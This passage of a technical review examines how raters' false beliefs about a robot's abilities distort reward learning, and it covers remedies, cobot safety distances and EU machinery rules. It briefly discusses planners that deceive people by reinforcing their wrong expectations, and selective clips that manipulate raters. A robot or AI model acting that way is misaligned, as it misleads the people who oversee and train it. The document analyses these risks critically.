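An engineer who can't find out the rater's belief may still be willing to assume a limit on how wrong it is. The robot can then choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose the believed spill chance could be anything up to 0.7. The umbrella ratings are then consistent with any $w$ from −3 to 4. Taking the umbrella loses 1 point, so it could be 4 points worse than going without, while going without could be at most 3 points worse than taking it. The robot therefore leaves the umbrella behind, which is the wrong choice for this rater.

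If we rule out negative values of $w$, the umbrella can be at most 1 point worse, so the robot now takes it. A limit on the belief is therefore much more useful together with a limit on the preference. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny error about the dynamics removes any useful guarantee if the reward function can be anything.

The limit must also be wide enough. If the engineer assumes that the rater's belief is at most 0.3, $w$ can be no higher than 0, and the robot confidently does the wrong thing. A high $\lambda$ in Wei and colleagues' method carries a similar risk.

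### Changing what the person sees

All of these methods treat the rater's belief as fixed. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer can learn more by changing what a person experiences. Their simulated users repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates, and some users misperceive the results. The observer sees only the choices.

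The researchers first proved that watching a user's choices isn't enough to detect a misperception that never changes. For example, a user who mistakes half of all failures for successes will think an option that works 40% of the time works 70% of the time, because $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. This user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really worked 70% of the time. In simulations, none of the classifiers the researchers trained on the choices did better than chance.

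Confirmation bias, where people ignore failures more the surer they are of an option, is easier to detect. The observer makes an option fail many times in a row, and biased users carry on with it after unbiased users give up. In simulations, this separated the two groups well after 16 rounds if the observer could force users to keep choosing the option, and after 27 if the observer had to wait for them to choose it. The test gives no information about some biases that do not change.

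Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would annoy real people too much, and they oppose faking results outside the simulation. A test with a robot could use real results instead. Suppose the coffee rater's belief in a 0.7 spill chance carries as much weight as having watched ten trips. The robot then makes 20 real trips with the umbrella and spills the coffee on two. The rater's estimate falls to (7 + 2)/(10 + 20) = 0.3, and the chance that they pick the umbrella run rises from 4.7% to 73%. A rater who likes the robot to get wet and knew the true spill chance all along would stay at 4.7%.

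The two raters who gave identical ratings at the start now give different ones. But a rater with strong confirmation bias might dismiss the dry, spill-free trips as luck and keep giving the same ratings, and the learner would still wrongly infer that this rater likes the robot to get wet.

### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | Learns from | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
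| GeReL (Gong and Zhang) | Ratings | How raters turn wishes and beliefs into ratings |
| Known goals (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*) | People operating a machine | What people want in the training tasks |
| Bootstrapped return (Marklund and Van Roy) | Comparisons of clips | That people add up the rewards in a clip and their hopes for what follows |
| Questions about expectations (Mechergui and Sreedharan) | A written reward function and answers | The person's dynamics belief |
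| Questions about features (Merker and colleagues) | Human demonstrations | Which features might matter, and how much they vary when people ignore them |
| Detecting unexplained input (Bobu and colleagues) | Physical corrections | That people don't waste effort |
| Intervention (Biechy and colleagues) | Choices before and after a change | What kind of bias people might have |

Engineers can meet some of these requirements by design. They choose which runs to show, so they can include pairs that end in the same state, and they can set the goal of a training task themselves. Only experiments can show how people form their ratings. Knowing the person's dynamics belief is the most demanding requirement, because that belief is half of what the other methods try to learn. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning it first, with methods like GeReL or the one based on known goals. Any mistake at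 that stage would affect which questions the robot asks.

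## Correcting the rater's picture of the robot

Engineers who can't work out what a rater believes may still be able to make the belief more accurate. The simplest way is to tell the rater what the robot can't do. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about limits they wouldn't guess, such as a car's inability to turn as sharply as most, and giving them forecasts of what the robot will do well or badly. The owner of the vacuum cleaner only needs to be told that the robot gets stuck on hardwood.

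This advice depends on raters understanding what they are told. An engineer who tells a rater that a car has had little training data from wet roads knows which manoeuvres will go wrong, but the rater has to work that out. The study of household robots by Sheidlower and colleagues showed that even a plain success rate has limited value.

### Showing raters unselected runs

Second, Dandekar and colleagues advise alternating between rating and training. Raters watch some runs of the robot's current policy, then compare a batch of demonstrations. The program trains the robot on their answers, and the raters watch the new policy before starting the next batch. This takes little extra effort, because the robot only has to run a policy it already has. It may also show raters what effect their answers have.

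The main evidence that this could work comes from the driving-video study, in which one short video changed people's choices. Straight after the video, participants wrote down which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 scored these answers for how safe the car seemed, and answers from people who had watched bad driving scored lower. The video seems to have changed their opinion of the car as well as their choices.

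One video showed a flawless overtaking manoeuvre and the other showed the car drifting across lanes and crashing, so neither was a fair sample of one car's driving. The study is evidence that a video can change people's answers, but it didn't test whether a representative video makes those answers more useful for training. That would have required training a car on the answers, which the researchers leave to future work.

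Since a video can push raters in either direction, Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the runs shown are representative. Calibration means showing unfiltered runs of the current policy, including its failures. Hiding the failures to get the ratings one wants is manipulation, which undermines the raters' autonomy and makes their ratings less reliable.

Showing raters a representative sample of clips is a sensible rule, but such a sample can still mislead. If a car crashes on one trip in 100, a rater who watches 20 random trips has an 82% chance of seeing no crash. An engineer who adds a clip of a crash and says how rarely crashes happen breaks the rule but leaves the rater better informed. A better test is probably whether the clips and the explanation together give the rater an accurate picture of the robot.

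Unselected runs can also fail to show why the robot behaves as it does. A vacuum cleaner that has learned to avoid hardwood never drives onto it, so its owner could watch 100 unselected runs and see that it skips the living room without learning that the hardwood floor is the reason.

### Feedback for the person who teaches

People may not notice which of their ideas about a robot are wrong. Richter and colleagues tried to point out such mistakes automatically, using a measure called the *Mental Model Mismatch Score*. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot a puzzle similar to sudoku, with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. On each turn, the participant showed the robot three tokens and typed, in at most ten words, what they wanted it to learn. The robot saw only the tokens. Three blue ones taught it the concept "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that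 colours can be unique.

A language model matched the typed intention to a list of concepts, and a program then calculated the score for that turn:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{number of learned concepts that the person intended}}{\text{number of concepts learned}}$$

A score of 0 means the robot learned only what the person meant to teach. Someone who wants to teach "large" but shows three small tokens gets a 1, and so does anyone whose tokens teach the robot nothing. The feedback was based on the average score over all turns so far.

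One of the paper's examples doesn't fit this formula. A participant wants to teach different shapes and colours, but the tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the participant intended the one concept that the robot learned. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5. As written, the score reflects accidental lessons, but not a failed lesson if another one succeeds on the same turn.

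The researchers divided participants into three groups of 50. One group received feedback based on the score, another was told only whether the robot had learned something on the last turn, and the third received neither. Everyone had up to 25 turns, and after every fifth turn the robot filled in the puzzle using what it knew.

| Feedback | Average teaching score (out of 13) | Agreement with "I have a correct mental model" of how the robot learns (1 to 5) |
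|---|---|---|
| Based on the person's intention | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned something | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

The group that received intention-based feedback clearly taught better than the group that received none. Its advantage over the other feedback group is much less certain, because the p-value is just below 0.05 with a one-sided test and would be about 0.10 with the more usual two-sided test.

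The last column is more awkward for a method meant to correct people's ideas of the robot. Participants who received intention-based feedback were no more confident that they understood the robot, and they found the feedback harder to understand. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped by withholding praise when people taught something by accident, which kept them from repeating a mistaken strategy. People can also be poor judges of their own understanding, so a test of what they expected the robot to learn would have been more informative.

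The study concerned beliefs about how a robot learns, but a similar check might help raters who misjudge what a robot can do. A program could ask raters why they gave a low rating and compare their reason with the robot's true dynamics. If the owner writes that the vacuum cleaner should have gone into the living room, the program could reply that the cleaner would have got stuck there. This would work only for reasons that raters are aware of and bother to type.

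### Movements that reveal a limit

A robot can also show its limits by trying to do something it can't. An ordinary failure is often hard to interpret, since a robot that stops with its gripper on a cup could be stuck, broken or waiting for permission. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way to make such failures clearer. The robot keeps its gripper still and moves its elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the gripper would have gone. If the cup is too heavy, for example, the elbow rises while the gripper stays on the cup.

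A program chooses the movement by giving each body part a score:

$$\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert \, (\cos\theta)^k$$

Here $v_1$ is the movement of the body part, $v_2$ is the movement that the gripper can't make, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Large movements in the right direction score best. A higher $k$ makes direction more important. A movement that is 30 degrees off keeps 87% of its score if $k$ is 1, but only 65% if $k$ is 3, the value used in the study. The program also favours smooth movements and rules out collisions. The robot makes three attempts, each with a quick movement and a slower return.

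The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot. Half saw these movements, and half saw the robot repeat the failed action. When participants ranked four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the right one first, compared with 60% of the second. The first group also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five options, at 1.98 on average compared with 3.02. An average of 1 was hardly possible, because two of the options, "the cup is too heavy" and "the robot is not strong enough", describe nearly the same cause.

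People also found the robot that moved expressively more trustworthy, although both robots failed at the same tasks. That could be a problem if the extra trust makes people overestimate what else the robot can do. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people who understood a failure would judge the robot's other abilities more accurately, but their study measured only how well people understood the failure and what they thought of the robot.

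The method works only when something stops the gripper from moving further and the robot detects this. It can't show that a robot has poor vision or a weak grasp.

### Explaining what the person has wrong

A robot can have limits that are possible to describe in words but not to show through movement, but a long list of limits would overwhelm most people. Researchers in automated planning therefore study how to choose the facts that matter, a problem they call *model reconciliation*. The robot's plan may be the best according to its own model of itself and the world, but look poor to someone with a different model. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the plan look best to them too.

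*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes four kinds of explanation. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner thinks that it can grip hardwood and that its battery lasts two hours, when the battery really lasts one. The owner wants to know why the vacuum cleaner skipped the living room.

- A *model patch* corrects both mistakes.
- A *plan patch* corrects only mistakes about actions in the plan. It mentions the battery, which the robot uses all the time, but not the hardwood, which the robot never touched.
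- A *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look best. Here, that could be the hardwood alone.
- A *minimally monotonic* explanation is the smallest set that stays sufficient whatever plans the robot explains later.

The minimally complete explanation answers the owner's question but doesn't correct the false belief about the battery, which will distort the next rating. Someone who will rate many different runs therefore needs a fuller explanation than someone who asks about a single run.

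To test such explanations, the researchers asked 27 people to supervise a simulated search-and-rescue robot, using a map that might be out of date because of rubble. The robot proposed a route, and participants judged whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points to get an explanation in the form of corrections to the map.

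Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Chakraborti and colleagues don't compare these judgments with judgments of the same routes made without an explanation, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Participants also knew that their map might be wrong and had little reason to defend it. Someone who has distrusted robots for years might accept a correction less readily.

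The robot in this study knew exactly what was on each participant's map. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for assistive robots, because people don't want to spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) instead proposes a dialogue in which the person responds to each explanation and the robot uses the response to infer what they believe. GeReL's estimate of a rater's belief could serve the same purpose, though any error in it would lead the robot to correct the wrong thing.

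The robot's model can also be wrong. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that in model reconciliation the robot treats its model as correct and asks the person to change theirs. If the robot's model is wrong, the rater may reveal the error by objecting, but if they don't object, the explanation gives them a new false belief.

Model reconciliation also starts from a plan that is best by the robot's own standards. A robot that is still learning what the rater wants has no such plan, and its early demonstrations may be random. It can still tell the rater about the floor and the battery, but it can't yet determine which of these facts matters more.

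### Doing what the person expects

A robot can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects. This is called *explicable planning*. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) has the robot choose the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects, and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot should care about the difference. The distance should reflect how different the plans seem to the person, so the robot may have to learn it. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) learned it from people's feedback on a simulated car and a real delivery robot. In both cases, people found the resulting plans easier to make sense of than the robot's optimal ones.

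The umbrella example shows the harm this does when the expectation is wrong. The robot loses 1 point on average if it takes the umbrella and 4 if it doesn't, but the misinformed rater expects it to leave the umbrella behind. If an unexpected choice counts as a distance of 1, the total penalty is $1 + \alpha$ with the umbrella and 4 without it. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 3, the robot follows the rater's false belief and leaves the umbrella behind, losing an average of 3 more points per trip than if it had taken it.

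Chakraborti and colleagues measured a similar cost in their search-and-rescue task:

| Route | Average number of corrections in the explanation | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best according to the person's map | None | 16 |

The expected route cost almost three times as much as the best one, although the averages come from partly different maps. Even then, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because a wrong answer carried a larger penalty than asking did.

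Sometimes the robot can't do what the person expects. For example, an owner may expect a vacuum cleaner to clean the living room without getting stuck when no plan would achieve that. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a robot should recognise such cases. An explanation is then the only one of these remedies that could help.

The behaviour a person expects can also be dangerous. A passenger who thinks the car steers perfectly may expect it to drive close to a cliff. In *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023), an expert sets a safety bound, and the robot follows the person's expectation only as far as the bound allows. The method needs a list of separate states and actions. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (2025) extends the idea to robots that learn a policy, and adds a limit on how inefficient the behaviour may be. A minimum distance to other cars, for example, doesn't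 stop a car from accelerating and braking hard to squeeze into small gaps. With both limits, the car might vary its speed gently until a larger gap appears.

These limits help only if the robot measures the loss correctly. Suppose it may lose at most 2 points compared with its best plan. With the true penalty of 4 for getting wet, it would have to take the umbrella, because going without loses 3. But a robot that has learned from the misinformed ratings values getting wet at 2 points, so it ranks going without as the best plan and the limit has no effect. An expert's rule about distances between cars doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't come from the ratings.

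Explicable planning has a further drawback for a robot that learns from ratings, because it hides the evidence that the rater is wrong. The 2016 paper on expected behaviour mentions an extreme version, where a robot deceives people by "conforming to or reinforcing wrong human expectations". But a robot can reinforce a false belief without intending to deceive. If it always leaves the umbrella behind, the rater never sees that it can carry one safely.

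Standard explicable planning treats the person's expectation as fixed, but *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) models how that expectation changes as the person watches. In principle, a robot with such a model could act in ways that surprise the person at first if doing so gave them a better idea of what it can do.

### When the robot never gets to try

Most of these remedies assume that people will see, or at least accept, evidence that they are wrong. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching a robot is enough, because a cautious person might never let it try the action that would prove them wrong. They also cite research on risk suggesting that beliefs often survive contrary evidence, and add that people might blame a surprising outcome on something else.

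Ratings can keep the robot from trying the umbrella even if nobody forbids it. Suppose, as before, that the rater's belief in a 0.7 chance of a spill carries as much weight as ten trips. The rater would need to see more than ten umbrella trips, with the usual one spill in ten, before thinking the umbrella worth taking. But the rater's first ratings taught the robot that getting wet is worth 2 points. If the robot chooses by the softmax rule, it now takes the umbrella on only 4.7% of rainy trips, so the rater would have to watch more than 200 rainy trips to see ten with an umbrella. If the robot always takes the action it considers best, the rater will never see it take the umbrella.

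This is a serious problem for the advice to show unselected runs between rounds, because the mistaken ratings have already shaped the policy that produces those runs. It matters less for telling people the facts. In the cliff-walking trial, a few lines of text were enough to change people's beliefs, but those people had nothing to lose. A rater worried about their own coffee may be harder to convince.

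Shaheen and colleagues haven't tested whether people cling to their beliefs when they watch a robot, and they call for research on it. In the meantime, engineers can make sure raters see the disputed action by choosing some of the runs themselves. The robot could carry a cup of water under the umbrella 20 times, regardless of the ratings. To calibrate the raters without manipulating them, the engineers should show every spill and explain that the robot wouldn't normally have taken the umbrella.

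## Consequences for the safety of collaborative robots

In the coffee example, a false belief reduces the score by a few points per trip. With a collaborative robot, which moves while people share its workspace, a rater's false belief about how quickly the robot can stop can do much more harm. Gong and Zhang hoped that GeReL would make robots that work close to people safer, but nobody stood near a robot in their experiments.

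### From a rating to a near miss

A machine needs enough room to stop before an approaching person reaches it. Engineers calculate this distance with the standard ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

$$S = K \cdot T + D_{DS} + Z$$

$K$ is the person's assumed speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking, and $T$ is the total time the machine needs to react and stop. The other two terms add distance for reaching past the sensor and for uncertainties such as measurement error. If we count only the person's approach, a robot that needs 0.2 seconds requires 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m, and one that needs 0.6 seconds requires 0.96 m.

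The standard uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm, so the faster-stopping robot would need 0.40 m if someone might reach towards it. The 0.96 m figure doesn't change, because the standard allows the lower speed for distances above half a metre.

Both stopping times are realistic. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds for a UR5, a small industrial arm. Heavier or faster robots can take much longer to stop.

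The robot also keeps moving while it brakes. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, include this in the minimum distance:

$$R \geq v\,t_r + v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking rate and $v_h$ the person's speed. $C$ covers sensor error and how far someone can intrude before the sensor detects them. Suppose both robots move at 1 m/s and react in 0.1 seconds, but one brakes at 10 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s². Before $C$ is added, the first stops in 0.2 seconds and needs 0.47 m, while the second stops in 0.6 seconds and needs 1.31 m. The safety distance was 1.74 m in one of the two working factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied.

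Suppose a rater watches a recording of the slower-stopping robot passing 0.5 m from a worker, and believes the robot can stop in 0.2 seconds. By the simple calculation, the rater thinks there is 0.18 m to spare. In fact, if the worker had stepped towards the robot, they would have reached it after 0.31 seconds, 0.29 seconds before it could stop. The worker stood still, so the recording shows a quick, smooth pass, and the rater gives it a high rating.

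Since nothing went wrong in the recording, telling raters the true stopping time helps only if they also consider what could have happened.

The learner's conclusion can be worse than the rater's mistake. Suppose the close pass saves 2 points' worth of time compared with a wide one, and the worker steps towards the robot on one pass in 1,000 (both numbers are invented). The learner wants to find $c$, the penalty for hitting someone, and assumes that the rater knows the true stopping time. By its calculation, the close pass is better by $2 - 0.001c$. The rater thinks the robot would always stop in time, so to them it is better by 2. The learner has to solve

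$$2 - 0.001c = 2$$

which gives $c = 0$. It infers that the rater doesn't mind if the robot hits people. If the true penalty is 100,000, each close pass carries an average cost of 100 points to save 2. A robot trained on this reward will also ignore the risk of collisions elsewhere, for example when it carries something hot through a crowded room.

A simpler learner might treat the distance itself as the preference and infer that the rater accepts any pass wider than about 0.32 m. That distance is 0.64 m too close for this robot, but the mistaken inference does less damage in other situations.

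### When the rater expects too little

A rater can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a robot needs 0.6 seconds to stop when it needs only 0.2. The rater will then give low ratings to any pass closer than 0.96 m, so the robot learns to take detours. In an aisle where it can leave only 0.8 m of clearance, it waits until the person has gone.

A waiting robot is safe in itself, but people may lose patience with it. Someone who is behind schedule might reach past the stationary arm to finish the job or switch the robot off. A worker who enters the robot's area ten times a shift instead of once has ten times as many chances of being hurt by a hidden fault.

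How often this happens is unclear. The cliff-walking trial included a rough imitation of an off-switch, but interrupting a plan on a screen is quite different from dealing with a robot that blocks an aisle.

Switching off an industrial arm usually makes it safe, but cutting power to a two-legged robot in mid-stride makes it fall. A person who switches the robot off because they wrongly think it is about to lose control can therefore cause the accident they were trying to prevent.

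### What ratings should and should not control

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes two methods that limit the danger when people and robots share a space. *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps enough distance between them for the robot to stop before it could hit anyone. *Power and force limiting* allows contact with a moving robot, but only if the energy that reaches the person stays below a threshold.

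Both methods cap the robot's speed. For force limiting, the calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness $k$ that can safely bear a force of $F_{\max}$. If the robot and the body part have effective masses $m_r$ and $m_h$, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}\right)}$$

With a force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a body mass of 40 kg (illustrative values), the speed limit for an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg is 0.34 m/s. An effective mass of 30 kg lowers it to 0.23 m/s. A rater watching a video can't see this difference in mass, so the speed limit shouldn't be based on what speed they find comfortable.

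Ratings are still the best source for many other choices, because only people can say how they like a robot to behave around them. A reasonable division is:

| Part of the behaviour | Who should decide | Likely effect of a misinformed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | Safety engineer, from measured stopping times | The robot comes too close |
| Force and speed limits | Safety engineer, from measurements | Impacts become harmful |
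| Protective stops | Safety engineer | The robot stops late or not at all |
| Route | Raters, within the limits | Detours, or routes that trigger many stops |
| Pace | Raters, below the tested maximum speed | The robot dawdles or hurries |
| Handover style | Raters, once an engineer has checked the object | Handovers are awkward |

The limits should be constraints, not penalties in the learned reward. Ratings can reduce a penalty to zero, as with $c = 0$ above, whereas a constraint rules out certain actions however much reward they would bring. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the separation limit into the robot's controller as a constraint. The controller predicts how close the person and the robot could come while the robot brakes, and uses that distance to constrain its commands. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration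 stays constant during braking, so it also needs a margin for sudden movements.

A tendency to keep away from people gives weaker protection than a guaranteed separation distance. The study that used the UR5 figures made a robot move as if springs and dampers pushed it away from people's hands. This didn't guarantee the required separation distance, so the researchers had to measure how long the robot spent inside it. They also assumed that people approach at only 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, a person would cover 0.37 m before the robot stopped, instead of 0.18 m.

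The robot's speed shows that the two halves of the table affect each other. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a robot moving at 0.5 m/s stops in 0.35 seconds, during which an approaching person covers 0.56 m. If raters teach it to move at 1 m/s, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and the person covers 0.96 m. An engineer who measured the stopping time at the old speed would then be relying on a distance that is too short. The safety system must therefore either cap the speed or allow for the longest stop that the learned behaviour could require.

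Ratings can also lead people to change the limits. If a robot keeps trying to pass at 0.5 m, a correctly set monitor will keep stopping it. The stops prevent injury but waste time, so a manager might want to shrink the protected area. That is sometimes acceptable, but a smaller area requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder.

Bajrami and colleagues handled such a change sensibly. Their camera recorded where people walked around a robot over several shifts. Their program proposed a safety distance of 1.44 m instead of 1.74 m for one cell, based on the time lost to stops and slower movement. The camera had no connection to the safety controls, and a safety engineer had to review the proposal. A mistake by the program could therefore lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't make the cell less safe by itself. Average productivity in the two cells rose by 9%. If people rate closer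 passes more highly, a safety engineer could review the proposed change in the same way.

### Humanoids and home robots

Separating the safety controls from the learned behaviour is harder if the robot has to balance. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m area. They surrounded it with conventional safety equipment, including a light curtain that detects anyone entering. Established methods can assess this equipment up to the point where the safety controller sends the stop command. The robot's response then depends on its own balancing program, which has no safety certification and runs on an ordinary computer.

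The G1 took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. If it has one foot in the air, it must finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total stopping time, including detection and communication, at about 1.1 seconds. A walking person covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace. If the robot is also walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s (an invented speed), it covers another 0.55 m, not counting the distance it needs to slow down.

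The true worst case may be slightly longer than 1.1 seconds, because that figure appears to assume the normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which would bring the total to about 1.27 seconds. In 12 tests where the researchers interrupted communication, the robot always reached a stable standstill, but took up to 1.3 seconds.

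These figures matter for learning from ratings because the same program makes the robot walk and stop. If raters prefer long, flowing strides, training the robot to produce them could keep it on one foot for longer and so delay its stops, even though nobody rated stopping. Engineers can leave the balancing program out of the training, or measure the stopping time again after every change.

In home robots that run on large learned models, a single network may determine the route, pace and grip strength, so ratings of one can change the others. Developers can still set fixed limits on speed and force in the motor controllers, but a robot can do serious harm within those limits if it spills boiling water or hands a knife to a child. An engineer can check each object in a factory beforehand, but in a home the learned model has to recognise the danger, so part of the safety decision depends on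 a model that the ratings train.

Owners of the robots on sale in 2026 also can't easily tell what they are rating. When an employee remotely supervises a NEO, the owner might be rating the robot, the employee or both. An owner who gives high ratings to careful movements around a toddler may be rewarding the employee's judgement, which the robot doesn't have when it works alone.

### What the rules require

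In December 2026, European rules for machines are in the middle of a changeover:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (industrial robots) | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 12100 (risk assessment for all machines) | ISO 10218-2 refers to the 2010 edition |
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Applies until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies in full from 20 January 2027 |
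| Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (changes to the rules on AI in machines) | In force since 27 July 2026, with detailed requirements due by August 2028 |
| Safety standard for industrial humanoids | None in August 2026, according to Ding and colleagues |

By 2025, ISO had begun work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. Until such a standard is available, manufacturers have to adapt rules written for machines that are safe once the power is off.

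The second part of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025), which covers complete robot installations, now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for collaborative robots. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be shown to be safe. This reasoning applies to robots that learn from ratings, since new ratings can change the program while the robot stays the same. CEN, the European standards body, has set March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

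Neither part covers robots in homes or public places. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), also excludes mobile platforms and remotely operated arms. A humanoid that tidies a living room with help from a remote employee is therefore outside its scope.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) is broader, but it excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. This exclusion probably applies to robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear how authorities would classify a humanoid home robot.

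#### Foreseeable misuse

The Regulation requires that foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. This fits a rater's honest mistake better than the separate rules on misuse do. Under those rules, manufacturers must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Regulation defines as unintended use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 10218-2 similarly covers misuse that the integrator, the company that installs the robot, can reasonably foresee. But a rater who gives an honest, mistaken score is doing what the developer asked, so calling this misuse seems a stretch.

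The Regulation also sets the same order for safety measures as ISO 12100. The manufacturer must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information about the remaining risks. Telling raters how long a robot takes to stop is useful, but under this order it can't replace a separation monitor.

#### Information for users

The manufacturer's instructions must describe the remaining risks and warn against known kinds of misuse. If the user isn't a professional, the instructions must suit the general level of education expected of such users. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety, which should prevent some of the false beliefs that come from publicity. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

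These rules are meant to protect people who use the machine or stand near it. Someone paid to rate recordings at home may do neither, and might never see the instructions. The developer would be responsible for giving that person the same information.

#### Behaviour that changes through learning

Under the Regulation, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, explicitly including during the learning phase. Ratings may therefore change a robot's route, but not if the change creates a hazard. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.

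An outside body must assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. This requirement doesn't apply to a learned route planner if a separate, conventional system provides all the safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have a practical as well as a technical reason to keep human ratings from influencing the safety limits.

The rules for stopping fit humanoids poorly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to the motors concerned, which would make a G1 collapse. Another rule allows the machine to stop with the power on if it monitors and maintains the stopped state. A manufacturer would presumably rely on that rule, but would still have to show that the balancing program is dependable enough.

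The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The term could cover only robots that keep learning after they are sold, or also robots that a developer trains on ratings before sale and then leaves unchanged. The second reading would cover far more products.

The latest amendment doesn't settle this. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act will no longer apply its detailed requirements for high-risk AI directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The existing safety requirements, including the one about learning, apply in the meantime.

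### What accident records can show

None of the studies of misinformed raters reports an injury. This is weak evidence that the problem is harmless, because most of the studies took place in simulation or on a screen. It is unknown whether a rater's misjudgment of a robot's abilities has led to any accident in a factory or a home.

Accident records are unlikely to show whether a rater's misjudgement contributed to an accident. When the Commission assesses how dangerous a type of machine is, it must consider accident statistics, injury databases, product alerts and known "close calls". These sources can show that a robot hit someone, but to trace the accident to a rating, an investigator would also need to know which version of the policy was running, which ratings had trained it and what the raters believed the robot could do when they rated it.

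The Regulation requires only some of this information to be kept. If software provides the safety functions of a self-evolving machine, data about its safety decisions must remain available for a year. Logs of changes to safety software must remain available for five years. These provisions do not require anyone to keep the ratings, and nobody can reliably reconstruct a rater's belief after an accident has shown it to be wrong.

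An investigator might also overlook the learned policy's part in an accident. If the policy brings a robot too close to a person and the separation monitor has the wrong stopping time, the investigator will probably name the monitor as the cause, which is correct but doesn't explain why the robot was there.

Many of the effects wouldn't appear in accident records. When the monitor works, a misjudged rating leads to extra stops instead of injuries. If raters have made a robot too cautious and a worker strains their back doing its job, the injury is recorded as a lifting injury. Even if the records contained no cases, this would mean little unless we knew how many robots had learned from ratings and how long they had worked near people.

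Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission's new requirements must include the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which may improve reporting. But these reports will identify misjudged ratings only if companies have kept the ratings and some record of what the raters believed the robot could do.

### Checks before deployment

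A company that wants to use a robot trained on ratings can test for these problems itself, starting by measuring how the robot actually stops. Pilz's guide recommends using the highest of ten measurements. For a robot that learns, the engineer should take these measurements at the highest speed and with the heaviest load that the learned behaviour may involve.

#### Record what raters believe

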